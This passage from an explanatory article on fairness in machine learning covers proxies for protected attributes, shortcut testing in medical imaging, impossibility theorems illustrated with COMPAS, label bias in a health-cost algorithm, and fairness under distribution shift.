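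The two definitions can conflict. In the 90% example, separate models for men and women would make the same predictions as the shared model, which predicts that every man is sick and every woman is healthy. Each sex has an error rate of 10% in both cases, so there is no error gap to amplify, even though the predictions are more skewed than the data.

Subramonian and colleagues derive formulas for the ratio in ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights. They first convert the inputs into random combinations, and the number of combinations represents a neural network's size. According to the formulas, a shared model can amplify the gap simply because the groups have different relationships between inputs and outcome, even if the groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading cue.

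Model size and training time both affect the result. In one set of experiments, models with more parameters than training examples generally widened the gap, and smaller models generally narrowed it. With a strong penalty or a short training time, the ratio stayed close to 1. This suggests developers could look for a training time that limits amplification, although the theory covers linear models and roughly bell-shaped data.

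Training one model on both groups can also help the worse-off group. In one experiment, researchers coloured images of digits red or green at random, then gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A model trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red. A shared model did about equally well on both, because the shapes it learned from the more accurately labelled red digits also occur in green ones.

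### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Removing sex from the inputs changes little if the other inputs contain good proxies for it. Suppose a model can correctly infer a patient's sex from an X-ray 95% of the time. In the 90% example, it will then classify 86% of sick people and 14% of healthy people as male. That gives odds of 6.1 to 1, which still outweigh the sign's 4 to 1. The best classifier now finds 95% of sick men and 5% of sick women.

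For this to happen, the proxy has to identify sex correctly more than 87.5% of the time. It can combine several inputs. A majority vote of eleven independent clues, each matching a person's sex only 70% of the time, is correct about 92% of the time. A developer who checked the clues one at a time might consider all of them harmless.

Medical images contain proxies that people cannot see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from such images.

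The researchers tested whether simpler factors could explain how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached at most 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference. In most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, and they could still predict race from images so heavily filtered that no anatomy was visible. A developer therefore cannot remove the information about race by cropping out one region.

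The result does not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but not race. Their limited ability to predict race did not carry over well between hospitals and seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Proxies also occur in simple tables of numbers. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) predicted the recorded race or ethnicity of intensive-care patients from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They compared groups of patients with similar ages, diagnoses and severity of illness. The AUC was 0.74 for distinguishing Black from white patients and 0.67 for Hispanic from white patients.

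Pulse oximeters, which are less accurate on darker skin, were the strongest source of information about race. A model using heart rate, breathing rate and pulse oximeter readings distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.72. The AUC fell to 0.60 when the researchers replaced the oximeter readings with measurements from a tube in an artery. An instrument's errors can therefore give a model a proxy for race as well as a wrong oxygen value.

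### Detecting a group is different from using it

A model can contain information about a group without using it to predict the outcome. In a common test, researchers freeze the representations of a network trained to detect disease, then train a new last layer to predict race from them. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) argues that success on this test is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network uses race.

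Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, u and v. The sum u + v indicates disease, the difference u − v indicates sex, and the sum and difference are unrelated. The disease model's last layer uses only the sum, so its predictions contain no information about sex. A new last layer trained on the same representation can still compute the difference and identify every patient's sex.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore change the amount of group information in a model and check whether its unfairness changes too. For age, the test has four steps:

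1. Add a second output to the disease model, which predicts the patient's age from the same representation.
2. Train many versions, varying the second output's influence. A positive setting puts more information about age into the representation, and a negative one removes it. The researchers used 25 settings and trained five models with each.
3. Freeze each representation, train a new last layer to predict age from it, and record the error. A small error means that the representation contains a lot of information about age.
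4. Measure how strongly the true and false positive rates vary with age, and calculate the correlation between this unfairness and the amount of age information.

They applied the test to fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and to acne in pictures of skin. In the fluid experiments, they also removed some patients from the training data to strengthen or weaken the correlation between age and disease. In the table, a positive number means models with more information about the attribute were less fair.

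| Task and attribute | Correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid, age: original data | 0.22 | Yes |
| Fluid, age: correlation with disease strengthened | 0.67 | Yes |
| Fluid, age: correlation with disease weakened | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart, race | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne, age | 0.18 | No |

The fluid experiments also show that the amount of information a model contains about age is, by itself, a poor measure of its fairness. Among models that contained about the same amount, those trained on the balanced data were almost perfectly fair. But in those trained on data with the strengthened correlation, the odds of a patient being flagged changed by an average of 47% per decade of age, even among patients with the same true condition.

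Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut caused some of the unfairness in the fluid and heart models but was not the main cause in the acne model. That model was worse at recognising acne in older patients, perhaps because acne looks different in them or because there were too few examples. The negative result for acne is weak because the correlation, 0.18, is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original fluid data, and it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The test also detects only whether a shortcut is present, not how much of the gap it causes.

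Another way to test whether a model uses an attribute is to remove it from a finished representation. Kim, Kim and colleagues did this with six existing image models and 230,697 X-rays in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026). They subtracted from each representation the part that a linear formula could predict from the attribute, then retrained the last layer to detect disease. Sex was easy to read from the original representations (an AUC of 0.94), but removing it lowered the AUC for disease by less than 0.001. Removing race lowered it by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read, yet removing it lowered the AUC by 0.018.

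The strength of the association between an attribute and the disease mattered more, and explained about half the variation in these losses. This fits the odds calculation, in which sex affects the decision only if it is strong evidence. Removing race also barely changed the gap in AUC between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. However, the method removes only linear information, and a more flexible model could still identify sex and race afterwards.

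In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained many networks with different settings on chest X-rays. The networks with more information about a group also had larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise X-rays with no disease, and 0.59 for sex when it was to detect a collapsed lung. Some settings might have increased both the group information and the gap without one causing the other, so this is weaker evidence that the networks use the information than an experiment that changes it directly would be.

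The studies also differed in how the models were trained. Kim and colleagues froze representations that models had learned from other data and retrained only the last layer. Brown, Yang and their colleagues trained whole networks on the disease labels, which gave the networks more opportunity to learn representations that encode a shortcut. A reassuring result for a model with frozen representations may therefore not hold after a hospital retrains the whole network on its own records.

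Some gaps between groups come from which patients are in the test set. Among patients with a finding in one set of X-rays, Glocker and colleagues' model wrongly reported no disease for 23% of Black patients and 20% of white patients. After the researchers resampled the test set to give the groups similar ages and disease rates, both figures were 20%. The model still detected fluid less often in Black patients who had it (72%) than in white patients who had it (78%).

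### When is a group cue legitimate information?

Researchers disagree about whether using group membership is wrong in itself. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 415 papers and found that many confuse unequal performance across groups with predictions that depend on group membership. Li and colleagues count any such dependence as bias, which amounts to requiring demographic parity. Even a perfect breast cancer detector would be biased by that standard, because it would predict cancer more often for women than for men.

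Brown and colleagues take the opposite view of such cases, because a model may make worse predictions if it doesn't use differences in risk between groups. Breast cancer, for example, is more common in women, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. They call the use of a protected attribute a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and they leave the user to decide what "considerably" means.

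That definition depends on the data used to measure performance. When the researchers strengthened the correlation between age and fluid, the average AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.901 because age became more informative. If the test patients are selected in the same way as the training patients, an artificial correlation looks like useful medical knowledge. To find out whether the correlation exists among the people the model will serve, a developer needs data on those people.

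Even when the correlation between group and outcome has a biological cause, a model's reliance on it may be unfair. Yang and colleagues describe shortcuts as correlations with no real clinical basis, which would exclude the link between age and heart disease. Brown and colleagues argue, in effect, that a model can give too much weight to a real risk factor and too little to the patient's own symptoms. It then fails patients who are unusual for their group, such as men with breast cancer and dark-skinned people with melanoma.

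Race is harder to defend as an input than age because it is a social category that often stands in for something else. Brown and colleagues suggest that any use of such an attribute is likely to be a shortcut. In Kim and colleagues' data, the association between race and what the X-rays showed was concentrated in a few findings and was largely explained by other illnesses, such as heart failure. If a hospital records those illnesses, a model can use them directly, and race adds less information. If the hospital doesn't record them, removing race may also remove information about a real difference in health.

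People can disagree about how to use a correlation even if it is real and lasting and the diagnoses are correct. Suppose the 90% example describes the true population. The table compares three rules. The last rule combines sex and the sign, and flags anyone whose risk is above 25%.

| Rule | Sick men missed | Sick women missed | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow sex alone | 0 of 450 | 50 of 50 | 50 |
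| Follow the sign alone | 90 of 450 | 10 of 50 | 100 |
| Use both, flag above 25% | 0 of 450 | 10 of 50 | 140 |

The second rule, which ignores sex, gives men and women the same true positive rate, 80%. The third, which uses both cues with the lower cut-off, finds just as many sick women and 90 more sick men, but it has an equal opportunity gap of 20 percentage points and flags every healthy man. Someone who objects to predictions that depend on sex at all will prefer the second rule, and someone who mainly wants to find the sick will prefer the third. The first rule, which average-loss training produces, is the only one of the three that misses every sick woman.

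## What if the recorded outcomes differ between groups?

So far the calculations have taken every diagnosis as correct. Suppose a hospital's records show a disease in 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. The disease may really be that much rarer in group 1. Or half of each group may have it, and doctors diagnose every sick person in group 0 but only 40% of the sick people in group 1. If doctors never diagnose a healthy person, then

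recorded rate = base rate × share of sick people diagnosed

and 50% × 40% also gives 20%. In the first case the labels are right, and a model can learn something true from them. In the second there is label bias, and a model that fits the labels well will miss the same people the doctors missed.

### When the base rates really differ

In the first case, the records are right. Each group has 500 people, and a model finds 80% of the sick people in both. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are sick, is also 80% in both.

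| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 250 of 500 (50%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Sick people the model flags | 200 of 250 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Flagged people who are sick | 200 of 250 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Healthy people the model flags | 50 of 250 (20%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |

A healthy person in group 0 is four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in group 1. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this is unavoidable, because the other three quantities fix the false positive rate (FPR):

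FPR = p / (1 − p) · (1 − PPV) / PPV · TPR

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the precision (or "positive predictive value") and TPR is the true positive rate. True positives make up a fraction p · TPR of the group, and there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for each true positive, here 0.25. Multiplying these gives the false positives as a fraction of the group, and dividing by 1 − p, the healthy fraction, gives the false positive rate. This rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group 0 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group 1.

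Chouldechova used the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, and called the score biased against Black people. According to the first version of Chouldechova's paper (2016), COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. Among defendants who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

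Both sides' figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these rates, the identity gives a precision of about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Because precision was so similar and the base rates so different, the error rates could not match.

Even when the gap follows from arithmetic, it can harm people. If a court added a year to the sentence of everyone rated high-risk, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average about 2.6 months more than white defendants (0.22 × 12). Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

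If the recorded outcomes differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot have the same precision, false positive rate and true positive rate in both, and the consequences depend on which measure is allowed to differ. To bring the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the rate for white defendants at equal precision, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. In the disease example, a model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups would have a precision of 80% in group 0 but only 50% in group 1, where half the alarms would be false.

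### What the impossibility results rule out

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They consider three requirements:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% are truly positive, and likewise for every other score.
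- **Balance for the positive class.** Truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** Truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of a group's truly positive members and y that of its truly negative members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate:

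p · x + (1 − p) · y = p

which rearranges to y = p / (1 − p) · (1 − x). If x is 0.8 in both groups, y is 0.20 where the base rate is 50% and 0.05 where it is 20%, the same pair of numbers as in the table. The two values of y can be equal only if the base rates are equal or x is 1, and in the latter case every positive person scores 1 and every negative person scores 0. Nothing in this depends on how anyone arrived at the scores, so it applies to judges and doctors as much as to software.

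Adding demographic parity makes the problem worse. *The Pokémon Theorem*, a 2026 paper on lists of fairness criteria, shows that if base rates differ, removing all group information from the features, both overall and within each outcome, also removes all information about the outcome. In the disease example, a model that flags 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in both groups flags 50% of group 0 and 32% of group 1. To flag equal shares of both groups while keeping error rates equal, it would have to flag sick and healthy people at the same rate.

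The theorems are less restrictive than people sometimes suppose. The model in the table has equal precision and equal true positive rates, so differing base rates alone do not excuse an equal opportunity gap. The remaining gap, in false positive rates, need not be large. With base rates of 50% and 45%, the false positive rates in the example would be 20% and 16%. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) points out that practitioners often accept approximate equality. Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version of their theorem, but it is restrictive only as the tolerance becomes small compared with the difference in base rates and the model's errors.

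*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that calibration and equal error rates can also be compatible if calibration applies to the scores and equal error rates apply to the yes-or-no decisions based on them. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) presents a method that keeps calibration and equalises a single measure of error cost. The method picks people at random from the better-served group and replaces their personal predictions with their group's base rate, which would be hard to defend to a patient.

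Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which requirement to give up. Their theorem also takes the outcomes as given, so it cannot show whether a difference in recorded rates is real.

### When the labels are wrong

Chouldechova questions whether the COMPAS data accurately measure reoffending, since they include only offenders who came to the attention of the police. According to FBI statistics cited in the paper, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, both the base rates and the error rates are misleading.

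Suppose that in the disease example the model and the records stay the same, but half of group 1 is really sick and doctors diagnosed only 100 of those 250 people. The model flags 100 people in the group, 80 with a diagnosis and 20 without. If all 20 are undiagnosed cases, the model has found 100 of the 250 sick people, or 40%. If none are, it has found 32%. The true positive rate in group 0 is still 80%, so the real equal opportunity gap is at least 40 percentage points, but an audit against the diagnoses would show no gap.

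In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) worked out how conclusions about a risk score change under different assumptions about how arrests misrepresent offences. On two criminal justice datasets, even small biases in the labels were enough to call the conclusions into question.

Researchers who study image models call this the "biased ruler" effect. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) corrupts the object outlines that models train on, then scores the models by how much their outlines overlap with the reference ones. On CelebA, when the corruption level rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% measured against the corrupted outlines, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% measured against clean ones. A developer who relied on the corrupted outlines would think the model had become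 fairer.

Including equal numbers of people from each group does not prevent this problem. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), training on biased labels amplified the bias even with balanced age groups.

Adding inputs can also do harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider a model that predicts arrest as a stand-in for criminal behaviour. A person's number of past arrests depends on both their behaviour and how heavily police patrol their neighbourhood. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily patrolled neighbourhood has probably offended less, because police there catch more offences. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests raises their risk score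 for living there, when it should lower the score if the aim is to predict behaviour. They conclude that a developer should leave out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs. Applying this rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which the developer lacks.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

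In the best-known case of label bias, the records were accurate but measured the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people a year. The developer wanted to find patients with complex health needs but trained the model to predict their medical costs.

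The researchers had the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their bills and medical records. The tool looked fair as a predictor of cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was at or above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. These measurements matter because diagnoses can be missing from records, which would make the difference in chronic conditions look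 too small.

The disparity arises because patients with the same needs do not always receive the same care. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, patients' distrust of doctors, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. The model did not use race as an input, but even an accurate prediction of cost understates the needs of people who receive less care for the same illness.

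To estimate how many Black patients lost out, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure depends on how ill each patient actually was, which is information no model has in advance. A more practical estimate comes from training new models on the same kind of data with different labels, again without race, and examining the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

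| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the resulting model captured less of the total cost. This drawback matters much more to a health system trying to save money than to one trying to treat illness.

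Doctors corrected little of this. They reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then changed the label to a combination of predicted health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Because only the label changed, this is strong evidence that the original label caused most of the bias. As with the hiring model, more data of the same kind would not have helped.

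### Missing people and wrong labels compared

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, put the two problems side by side. They took seven datasets that fairness researchers often use, five of tables and two of medical images, and damaged the training data in controlled ways:

1. To create under-representation, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's examples, chosen at random.
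2. To create label bias, they changed the labels of 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive cases to negative.
3. To vary the proxies, they deleted the inputs most strongly correlated with the protected attribute, one after another.

The experiments left the test data unchanged, and each was repeated ten times. "Positive" usually meant an outcome that benefits a person, such as a high income or a good credit rating, or a disease that a doctor should find. The protected attribute was never an input. The measure of proxy strength was the AUC of a second model that predicted the attribute from the remaining inputs.

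The table shows the equal opportunity gap for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images. A gap of 0.08 means 8 percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the original data.

| Dataset, disadvantaged group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 0.08 | 0.21* | 0.21* | 0.55* | 0.93 |
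| Adult (income), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29* | 0.43* | 0.63* | 0.99 |
| Compas (no reoffence), Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (low local crime), non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67* | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German (good credit), people of 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25* | 0.79 |
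| NIH (chest disease), women | 0.01 | 0.06* | 0.09* | 0.48* | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin tumours), darker skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16* | 0.28* | 0.89 |

Removing the group entirely changed the gap significantly in three of the eight comparisons, and in one of those the gap narrowed. Removing 80% of the group made no significant difference in any of the eight. This may be because these groups resemble the rest in ways that matter for the prediction, as the latent separation hypothesis would suggest, but Ceccon and colleagues did not test this.

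Flipping labels did far more damage than removing women from the training data. In the Adult data, the model found 53% of high-earning women when trained on the original labels, 41% when trained on no women, and 5% when every high-earning woman in the training data had the wrong label. Its rate for men barely changed. Comparing the two extremes is lopsided, because removing women leaves the model without information about them, while flipping every positive label teaches it that no woman earns a high income. But flipping also did more damage at equal percentages. Removing 20% of the women left the gap at 0.09, while flipping 20% of the high earners' labels raised it to 0.21.

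### Why strong proxies make label bias worse

The four comparisons with a proxy AUC above 0.9 also had the four largest increases in the gap when all the labels were flipped. A loan example shows why. Suppose that among applicants with certain incomes and debts, 60% repay in both groups, but the records wrongly show half of group 1's repayments as defaults. The recorded repayment rates are then 60% for group 0 and 30% for group 1. If the other inputs identify each applicant's group, a model that approves anyone with a predicted repayment chance above 50% will approve group 0 and reject group 1. If those inputs contain no information about group membership, and the groups are equally large, the model will predict the average of 45% for everyone and reject both groups.

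In the second case the gap is zero, yet creditworthy people in both groups lose their loans. Something similar happened with the Compas data, where the proxies are weak. Flipping all the labels cut the share of non-reoffending defendants whom the model classified correctly from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants, but the gap hardly changed, from 0.17 to 0.15. With a support vector classifier instead, both shares fell to zero, and so did the gap. A developer who checked only the gap would have judged that model perfectly fair, even though it misclassified every non-reoffending defendant in both groups.

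The effect also depends on group size. If group 1 made up only a fifth of the loan applicants, the average recorded rate would be 54%, and a model without proxies would approve everyone. Ceccon and colleagues attribute the weak effect in the Folktables data to weak proxies, but it may also be partly due to the small number of non-white people, who make up 11% of the data.

Their third experiment kept the group's size fixed. As they deleted more of the inputs most correlated with sex from the Adult data, flipping labels widened the gap by less. This supports their explanation, but the deleted inputs may also have helped to predict income, so a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean better predictions for women.

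### Can leaving a group out be better?

Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two kinds of damage. With 20% of the positive labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons than including it did, probably because removing the group also removes the false labels.

The evidence for this is weak. The improvement ranged from 1 to 13 percentage points, and in five of the six cases it was smaller than its standard deviation across repetitions. The exception was marital status in the Adult data, where the improvement was 13 points with a standard deviation of 6. But in that case, leaving out unmarried people narrowed the gap by 7 points even when the labels were untouched. The result shows that adding badly labelled examples can fail to help a group, but not that excluding them is generally better.

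The larger claim, that the field overrates under-representation, depends on experiments in which the researchers treated the original labels as true. Their "unbiased" test data was a random sample of the original dataset. The Compas labels record rearrests, and the NIH labels are the ones that Weng and colleagues distrusted. If those labels already understate a group's positive cases, the measured gaps are wrong, including the ones that seemed not to change.

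Ceccon and colleagues also removed people at random, which is rarely how people go missing in practice, so their experiments provide little evidence about selective omission. Such omission may do as much harm as wrong labels. In the first hospital example, leaving half of group 1's sick members out of the records lowered its apparent disease rate from 20% to 11%, and labelling the same people healthy would lower it to 10%. A model that can recognise the group will learn almost the same thing from both datasets. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) accordingly considers data in which a group's positive cases can be missing, mislabelled or both.

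Some of the null results are also weak. In the German data, the original gap of 0.07 had a standard deviation of 0.13, so a change of several points could easily have gone unnoticed. Each protected attribute had only two values, so the average for "non-white" people could stay the same while one group lost and another gained.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as a general excuse to neglect inclusion. When carefully labelled data on a disadvantaged group are scarce, they would use the data first to test a model, because its errors on a group can't be measured if the test set excludes that group. They concede that it may be impossible to tell from a dataset whether its labels are biased or the groups really differ, and they advise developers to find and compare several possible target labels. Obermeyer and colleagues could make such a comparison because the hospital had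 kept records of both blood tests and bills.

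## What happens when a model meets people unlike those it was trained on?

A model trained on plentiful, correctly labelled data can still become unfair when another hospital adopts it, or when the original hospital keeps using it for ten years. The patients then differ from those in the training data, and they may differ more in one group than in another. Developers can easily miss this. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, point out that researchers commonly test a model on a random part of the data they collected for training, not on data from the people it will serve.

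### Five kinds of shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y, A) changes and which part stays fixed.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs and groups | The chance of the outcome for given inputs and group | A lender gets more young applicants, who repay as often as similar young people did before |
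| Label shift | How common the outcome is, overall or within groups | The inputs of people with a given outcome and group | Flu spreads in winter but causes the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | The chance of the outcome for given inputs | Often the mix of inputs | In a recession, people with the same income and debts default more often |
| Change in group shares | The sizes of the groups | Inputs and outcomes within each group | A veterans' hospital treats more women than before |
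| Correlation shift | How strongly group and outcome go together | Often the group sizes and the overall rate of the outcome | A disease that mostly affected men now affects both sexes equally |

These kinds of shift overlap. If a disease becomes more common only among women, that is a label shift within one group, and it usually also changes the correlation between sex and disease.

Papers also use these names differently. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) use "covariate shift" for any direct change in the inputs, such as photographs from a different camera. A new camera can change what a given image implies about the disease, and the table's definition of covariate shift excludes such changes.

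If nobody retrains the model, some shifts cannot affect some measures of fairness:

| The only change is in | Gap in the share flagged | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Base rates within groups | Can change | Stays the same |
| The chance of the outcome for given inputs | Stays the same | Can change |
| The mix of inputs within groups | Can change | Can change |

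The hospital model from the first example detects 90% of the sick people in group 0 and 70% in group 1. It wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people in group 0 and 10% in group 1, and it flags 22% of each group overall. If group 1 grows from half of the patients to 80%, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 87.6%, but the accuracy gap between the groups stays at 8 points.

Now suppose the groups keep their sizes and the disease becomes twice as common in group 1, rising from 20% to 40%. The share of a group that the model flags is

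base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

so the model now flags 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34% of group 1, and a model that satisfied demographic parity has a gap of 12 points. Its precision in group 1 rises from 64% to 82%, which matches group 0. The gap in true positive rates is still 20 points. The same change in the population has made the model less fair by one measure, fairer by another and no different by a third.

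Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result that if base rates change but the sick and healthy members of each group look the same as before, equalised odds still holds exactly. Demographic parity is lost unless the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other. In the hospital example, a 10-point rise in group 1's base rate would have to coincide with a rise of about 7 points in group 0's.

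### Severe and mild cases

Equal true positive rates can also disappear without any change to the model. Suppose it finds 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild cases in both groups. If a fraction s of a group's cases are severe, the group's true positive rate is

s × 95% + (1 − s) × 60%

| | Severe share, group 0 | Severe share, group 1 | True positive rate, group 0 | True positive rate, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
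| Hospital A | 50% | 50% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Hospital B | 80% | 20% | 88% | 67% |

The model passes an audit at hospital A but has an equal opportunity gap of 21 percentage points at hospital B. This could happen if most patients from group 0 came to hospital B as emergencies, while most patients from group 1 came through a screening programme. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call it "spectrum bias" when data do not cover the full range of patients and symptoms.

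The gap equals the 35-point difference between the detection rates for severe and mild cases multiplied by the 60-point difference between the groups' shares of severe cases. If the model detected severe and mild cases equally well, no mix of patients could create a gap. At a third hospital with the opposite mix, the gap would favour group 1.

Asiaee and Aryan's theorem assumes that the sick members of a group have the same distribution of inputs in both places. It does not apply here because the sick people in group 1 have milder signs of disease at hospital B.

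The gap in true positive rates is also a poor guide to which group suffers more harm. Of every 100 sick people in group 0 at hospital B, the model misses 12, of whom 4 are severely ill. Of every 100 in group 1, it misses 33, of whom only 1 is severely ill.

### From one state or hospital to another

In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues tested how well models trained in one American state work in another. They used data from the Census Bureau's mandatory American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. Their collection, Folktables, covers all fifty states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, which gives 255 datasets for each of five prediction tasks.

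In the main experiment, a model was trained on data from one state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested on the other 49. Both accuracy and the demographic parity gap by race varied substantially, and either could improve or get worse. The same was true of models adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in the training state. A state agency that borrows a model from another state therefore can't rely on that state's audit.

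Schrouff and colleagues found a larger failure in dermatology. They trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions, plus an "other" category, on 12,024 cases from a remote-consultation service with 17 sites in two American states. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new patients from the same service and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

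To find out what had changed, they drew a diagram of which variables influence which. They assumed that age and sex affect the skin condition, and that all three affect the photographs. For each variable they reweighted the data so that its causes had the same distribution in both places, then tested whether the variable itself still differed. All three parts of the data had changed:

- The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40.
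- Three conditions differed in frequency even after the researchers allowed for age and sex.
- The photographs differed even among patients with the same condition, age and sex. For one common growth in women over 65, the median case had five pictures in Colombia and three in the United States.

Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift. None of the assumptions that would let a fairness measure carry over was true. The tests can reveal a change but cannot prove that nothing changed, especially in a small sample. They also depend on the diagram being correct.

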